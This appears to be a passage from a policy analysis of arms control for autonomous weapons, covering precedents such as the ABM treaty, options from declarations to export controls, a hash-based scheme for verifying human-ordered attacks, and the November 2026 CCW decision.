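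Autonomous weapons may also spread easily because civilian companies develop much of the software and many of the parts. Smaller states and armed groups could convert commercial products into weapons, though with less range and reliability. Grünwald and Kehl still expect powerful systems to take a lot of money and time, and point out that terrorists can achieve similar effects by much simpler means. Neuneck suggested in 2014 that states without autonomous weapons might seek nuclear arms to deter an intervention by states that have them. Grünwald and Kehl doubt this because nuclear weapons may be no easier to acquire than autonomous ones. If the software does spread easily, that also weakens the case for a treaty somewhat, because it would be hard to keep out of weapons.

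### Could autonomous weapons save lives?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines may one day follow the law of war at least as well as people do, though never perfectly. Reducing accidental casualties is also one of the aims of the US Defense Department's 2019 AI strategy. Grünwald and Kehl accept that soldiers from technologically advanced countries would be safer, but they expect the risk to rise for enemy fighters and civilians.

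Even if each war killed fewer people, the overall effect would depend on how likely war became:

expected deaths = likelihood of war × deaths if war occurs

If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in a war but made war three times as likely, expected deaths would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If war became only 1.5 times as likely, expected deaths would fall by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

Grünwald and Kehl describe it as disputed whether autonomous weapons would lead states to use force sooner or more violently. They note that any technology that protects a state's own soldiers has a similar effect, so autonomy might only strengthen an existing trend. They add that faster intervention could sometimes prevent great suffering, for example where warlords terrorise a population. The case for early limits therefore rests less on how many wars there would be than on how bad an unintended war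 between nuclear powers could be.

### Blinding lasers and missile defence

States have occasionally limited a weapon before it spread, as they did with the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. All the relevant states considered these lasers too cruel and saw no military need for them, so the protocol is a precedent for acting early, but not for giving up a weapon that armed forces badly want.

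The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better precedent in this respect. The United States and the Soviet Union had developed and tested interceptors against nuclear missiles, and until the mid-1960s both preferred to continue. Then American scientists, including Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, argued that such defences could not protect a country and would lead the other side to build more missiles. A defence that did work might be worse, because it could take away the opponent's ability to retaliate. Soviet scientists came to share this view through exchanges with American colleagues. According to Dickow and colleagues, this change of view turned the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

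The treaty allowed each side a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites. It banned developing, testing or deploying interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Rockets and radars counted as missile defence only if a state had built, deployed or tested them for that purpose, so the treaty did not affect space flight. The United States was ahead in the technology, but in return it gained limits, through parallel talks, on the heavy missiles that the Soviet Union was building.

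The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is not a close match for autonomous weapons. It required agreement between only two governments, which shared a specific fear about nuclear retaliation. Autonomous weapons interest many states, have many uses, and may differ from remotely piloted ones only in their software. The treaty also lasted only as long as both governments believed in it, and the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. Neuneck called the treaty a milestone of arms control and feared that each new American government could now add defences that rivals would see as part of an offensive policy.

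Preventive treaties did not slow military technology as a whole. Altmann suggested in 2020 that states under threat probably trusted their own strength more than cooperation.

### Is it still early?

In 2015 Dickow and colleagues argued that limits made sense because few military robots were ready for series production and armed forces hesitated to buy them in large numbers. In 2019 Altmann expected that many weapons able to select and attack targets without human control could enter service between 2024 and 2029. Grünwald and Kehl wrote in 2020 that they knew of no autonomous weapon, but they meant a much more capable machine than the US definition requires.

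It is too late to prevent all autonomous weapons, as the US defines them, because armed forces already have Harpy and automatic naval guns such as the American Phalanx. Germany's new military AI concept also accepts some attacks without further human action. In Ukraine, jamming gives each side a reason to want weapons that need no radio link.

States can still set early limits on kinds of autonomous weapon that armed forces have not yet introduced. The missile defence treaty took a similar approach by capping existing interceptors and banning the development of others. States might now keep automatic defences against incoming missiles but agree not to develop swarms for attacking nuclear forces. Altmann considered the political situation in 2026 "extremely unfavorable" for preventive arms control, but he wanted the research done soon so that proposals would be ready if relations between the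 major powers improved.

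## Bans, binding rules and how compliance could be checked

No arms control treaty mentions autonomous weapons, but some would cover them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft without requiring that they have a crew, so an autonomous tank would have counted. Its negotiators apparently left out that requirement on purpose, because they feared that uncrewed weapons would otherwise escape the caps. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty altogether in 2015. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles was less clear about uncrewed weapons. Russia argued that armed American drones were forbidden cruise missiles, and the United States replied that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return from their missions. The dispute was still unresolved when the United States left the treaty in 2019.

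In their 2020 report for the Bundestag, Grünwald and Kehl look at new rules. They take their overview of possible measures from the 2017 Hamburg study that Neuneck co-wrote. The idea of a treaty outside the CCW appears only later in the chapter, in a part they do not credit to the study.

| Option | What it would limit | Who must agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nothing in law | The states that sign | They sign and carry on as before |
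| Binding CCW protocol | Use, perhaps also development and possession | All CCW states | One state objects |
| Treaty outside the CCW | The same, but only for members | The states that join | Major military powers stay away |
| Unilateral renunciation | One state's own weapons | Nobody else | Nobody follows |
| Export controls | Sales of weapons, parts and software | The main suppliers | Software and civilian parts get through |
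| Confidence-building measures | Nothing; states disclose what they have | The states that take part | Data are missing or wrong |
| Numerical or capability limits | Numbers, range or payload | The rivals in a region | Nobody can tell which weapons are autonomous |

### From a declaration to a treaty

In November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration in which states would affirm that people make the final decision on lethal force and that international humanitarian law applies in full. States would also exchange information, let observers watch demonstrations of new weapons, and later write a code of conduct. Many governments welcomed this as a compromise. However, the declaration mostly repeated what states had already accepted in Geneva, and a government could sign it without giving up any weapon.

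A binding CCW protocol could forbid a lot or very little. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. China also called for a protocol, but only to ban their use. In 2018 it described these weapons as impossible to stop once activated and as killing regardless of the target. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would have given up little by agreeing not to use it.

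States could also adopt narrower rules, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from towns and schools, limiting how long they operate, or requiring that someone can still call off an attack at a late stage. Such rules might attract governments that reject a full ban, but compliance would be harder to check because the same weapon would be legal in one place and illegal in another. Any protocol would also need consensus. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) counts more than 100 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and 10 against.

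Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel mines. A group of willing states and non-governmental organisations would write it quickly and hope that others join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 landmine treaty, although such mines are of limited use to strong armies. They have also not joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

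Both bans still influenced American policy for a while. From 2014 the United States followed the landmine treaty's main rules outside the Korean peninsula, and an earlier directive would have removed almost all cluster munitions from its active stocks by the end of 2018. The Trump administration cancelled the directive in 2017 and the landmine policy in 2020.

Grünwald and Kehl conclude that a treaty without the leading arms producers would hardly help. This is convincing for the arms race, because the main competitors would be outside the treaty, but less so for the protection of civilians, since each member would still restrain its own forces.

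Germany could also renounce autonomous weapons on its own, in a binding form that others could check. It would have to draw a credible line between acceptable and unacceptable military uses of AI, and its research funding and arms exports would have to respect it. As a weaker step, Germany could limit the range or payload of its own weapons, or use them only to protect its troops. Eckert's investigation showed that German policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

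### Exports, openness and numbers

Export controls already cover some large drones. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 states have agreed not to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, except in special cases. China, Israel and Iran are not members, and American manufacturers complain that they lose sales to Chinese competitors. Another group of states, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lists some software for export control, such as programs that analyse sensor data, and could add programs that select targets. But AI researchers routinely publish their source code, and anyone can send a copy abroad. In *Chancen für neue nicht-nukleare Rüstungskontrolle*, Neuneck and Schneider summarise Max Mutschler's finding that the Arms Trade Treaty has done little to stop irresponsible transfers, partly because it has no means of control or punishment.

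Confidence-building measures require less of governments. Under the Vienna Document, 57 states in Europe, North America and Asia exchange data on troops and heavy weapons, announce large exercises and show each other new types of weapon. Grünwald and Kehl think a worldwide version that includes autonomous weapons would be effective. They rely heavily on the Hamburg study here, but do not say whether this idea comes from it.

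The voluntary UN arms register shows how such exchanges can fail. Germany reported that in 2016 it exported 41 tanks to Indonesia, 33 to Qatar, 7 to Singapore and 1 to Switzerland. Indonesia and Qatar submitted no import data, and Singapore and Switzerland filed reports that omitted the tanks. Governments' figures for autonomous weapons will probably be even less consistent than their figures for tanks.

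Numerical limits on heavy weapons worked in Europe because inspectors could recognise and count the weapons. Alwardt and Polle think limits on hardware alone are becoming unrealistic, since anyone can arm a civilian vehicle and new software can make a partly autonomous weapon fully autonomous. One way to address this would be to cap the number of armed uncrewed aircraft, autonomous or not. That would at least limit swarm size, but armies would have to accept a limit on the remotely piloted drones they already depend on.

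Neuneck does not choose one of these options for conventionally armed autonomous weapons in any known text. The overview from the 2017 study compares measures without recommending one. The ban on new nuclear delivery systems that he proposed at Wuppertal would be easier to check because a nuclear warhead is a physical object that inspectors can measure.

### Why inspectors can count aircraft but not check software

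Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays with characteristic energies, and plutonium also emits neutrons, so an inspector with a detector can find evidence of a warhead. An underground nuclear test of one kiloton in hard rock produces a seismic signal of about magnitude 4, which distant instruments can pick up. Thick shielding can hide uranium and a large cavity can muffle a small test, but both take effort, and the work may itself attract attention.

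Autonomy leaves no comparable trace. Suppose a treaty allows a state 20 remotely piloted armed aircraft but no autonomous ones. Inspectors visit the base, count 20 aircraft, and compare the bomb bays and the attachment points under the wings with the state's declaration. They still do not know whether the onboard computer can choose a target and fire without a command, because an aircraft with that software looks and weighs the same as one without it.

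Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's program. Armed forces would probably refuse, because an enemy could learn from it how the weapon finds its targets and how to fool it. Even if they agreed, they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that going from a semi-autonomous to a fully autonomous weapon could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software.

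A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, since inspectors could look for guns and bomb bays. But it is unrealistic, because about 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft by 2024, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

Altmann notes that some governments have used the verification problem as a pretext when they did not want to argue openly against arms control. Verification was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies later published reports on the technical questions, in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

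### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards, since nobody can reliably check the weapons beforehand. A treaty would require a person to order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international organisation would verify this in five steps.

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon records when it fires. The state keeps both records in "black boxes".
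2. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record. Even a tiny change to the record gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores the station's code and the time. The station also sends the code to a glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact. The time of the command must be earlier than the time of firing.
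4. Inspectors regularly collect the codes, which tell them nothing about tactics or the weapon's design.
5. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the inspectors ask for the full records of some attacks. They calculate the codes again and compare them with those they collected.

A simplified example shows why the state cannot easily rewrite a record. Suppose the record contains three numbers: operator 5, target 12, and the 2 seconds the operator spent looking at the target. The code is calculated by multiplying these numbers by 1, 2 and 3 respectively, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 11. The sum is 5 + 24 + 6 = 35, so the code is 2. If the state later claims that the operator looked for 20 seconds, the sum becomes 5 + 24 + 60 = 89 and the code becomes 1, which does not match the code the inspectors hold.

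This code is too simple for real use. If the state claimed 13 seconds instead, the sum would be 68 and the code would still be 2. A common type of real hash has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody could find a matching false record by trial and error.

Inspectors would not need to open every record. Suppose a state carries out 100 attacks and lets a computer give the command in 5 of them. If the inspectors open 20 records at random, they miss the cheating only if all 5 are among the 80 they leave closed:

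chance of missing all five = 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

They would therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one case. With 45 records, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. They could also pick attacks that look suspicious, for example because a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or because a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

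The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a false record. The hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the attack, so a state could still put a staged or computer-generated video into the black box at the time. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study possible ways of cheating. He suggests that later hardware tests could follow the example of the nuclear disarmament partnership in which Neuneck represents Germany. Its members have a similar problem because they want to confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design.

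Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. The need for a radio link is a more serious obstacle. If jamming cut the link, a weapon that complied with the treaty would not be allowed to fire, so armies would lose one of their main reasons for wanting autonomy.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, provided that they protect a place or vehicle with people in it and that someone supervises them. These defences would never be allowed to attack people autonomously. The German defence ministry's 2026 examples go beyond this exemption because they include attack boats and enemy positions, which have people in them.

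### Hidden stocks and surprise attacks

Grünwald and Kehl object that attack records cover only the use of weapons. In conventional arms control, states also need to know what others are developing, buying and storing, for as long as the treaty lasts. A state could put autonomous software on 1,000 aircraft and keep it switched off until a war. Inspectors would have no attacks to examine before then, and might see the first records a year too late.

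This objection matters most for crisis stability. A commander who suspects that the other side's fleet has a hidden autonomous mode still has a reason to fire first, and the prospect of a later investigation does little to weaken that reason.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann want to combine the records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, build and store remotely operated weapons. They expect national intelligence to discover any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. In their 2013 paper, they add that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. Grünwald and Kehl accept that attack records could be useful as part of such a wider system.

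The point about testing is reasonable for a large swarm, whose aircraft have to practise together, but weaker for a single drone that recognises vehicles. Engineers can do much of the drone's testing in simulation, and a test flight looks the same from outside whether a person or a computer gives the command to fire.

### Would states obey a rule they cannot fully verify?

Some experts think verification is not the main obstacle. Scharre argues that a ban's prospects depend on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is, and that many banned weapons had little military value. The legal scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Robert McLaughlin share Müller's doubt that states will give up a weapon before they fully understand it. They expect the most useful weapons to be the hardest to restrict.

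However, states regularly respect some rules on using weapons that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. But armies lost little by giving these weapons up, so the examples do not refute Scharre's argument.

The general law of war is a better comparison. It forbids killing prisoners, even though guarding them takes soldiers away from the fighting, and no inspectors check compliance in advance. Armies sometimes break the rule, but many train their soldiers to follow it, and courts can punish violators. A rule that a person must order each attack could work similarly. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws with penalties, and a duty for soldiers to refuse to take part in violations.

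Sparing prisoners, however, rarely decides a battle, whereas waiting for a human command could lose one if the enemy does not wait. A rule on use is therefore most likely to hold where speed matters little, for example in attacks on people in a town, and least likely to hold between two equally strong forces, where the danger of escalation is greatest.

The 2017 study leaves some room for a rule of this kind, because Neuneck and his co-authors considered verification necessary for a ban and for limits on arsenals, but only "possibly" necessary for international rules on use.

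### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Geneva expert group ended its three-year mandate in early September 2026 by agreeing on a non-binding text after negotiating through the night. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, writes that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the end. The United States wanted more leeway, above all on how people exercise their judgement. According to Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, changes in the last hours weakened both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians.

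The CCW's review conference then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted negotiations to begin in 2026 and lead to a legally binding result. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference left open whether the accord would be legally binding.

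Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. ABC News reports that the campaigners blame Russia for most of the obstruction, and that both countries want fewer limits on developing these weapons. American diplomats had already argued in 2018 that it was too early to negotiate any political or legal document, partly because AI might help armies spare civilians. That year, Russia doubted that states could agree on criteria for a minimum of human control and preferred that each state apply its own standards.

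The experts' new task is to work out the accord itself, not just its elements. This is somewhat more ambitious than the 2023 mandate, which *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* calls "weak and without ambition". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

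Blanchard had warned in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the debate was stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference postponed that question, which may help somewhat, because the experts can first work out what the rules should forbid. The same sentence on human control could appear in a declaration or a treaty. Any one state can still block the result in 2028, but the seven countries that wanted negotiations would then have a draft they could take outside the CCW, as others did with landmines.
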